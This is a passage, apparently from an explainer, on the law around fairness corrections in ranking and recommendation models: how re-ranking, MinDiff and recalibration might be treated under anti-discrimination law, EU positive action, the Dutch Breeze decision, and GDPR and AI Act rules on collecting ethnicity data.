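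I find Kim's distinction more convincing for a new model than for one already in use. Platforms retrain their models constantly, so a "new" model often re-ranks people who have already applied. A court would have to decide whether re-ranking them is more like designing an exam or throwing out its results.

The disagreement affects which methods are legally safest. Correcting bad labels or dropping a feature irrelevant to the job is fairly easy to defend because it makes the model more accurate or relevant for everyone. A MinDiff penalty, which needs group labels only in training, is probably easier to defend than recalibrating scores by gender. Re-ranking to match the gender mix of a candidate pool looks most like a quota. LinkedIn's rule of first trying fixes that don't use demographic data therefore also makes legal sense, although those fixes did little for People Also Viewed.

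European lawyers have a version of the same argument. EU law permits "positive action" to help disadvantaged groups, but the EU's top court has rejected automatic and unconditional preferences. Many fairness corrections would be hard to justify if they all counted as positive action. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts et al., 2024) argues that such corrections often just prevent discrimination, and that calling them positive action wrongly assumes the uncorrected model was neutral. The Dutch institute took a similar view in 2023 when it considered the dating app Breeze, which suspected that its algorithm disadvantaged people with darker skin or non-Dutch origins. The institute said Breeze was both allowed and required to change the algorithm to prevent this.

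Before making such a change, a company has to measure the problem. For ethnicity, the GDPR generally forbids collecting the necessary data without explicit consent or another specific exception. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* examines whether the GDPR needs a new exception for this purpose. The AI Act contains one for high-risk systems, under strict conditions. It would cover a system that places job ads, but not a feed that hides some creators' posts, because such a feed isn't high-risk. The feed's engineers would have to look for another legal basis.
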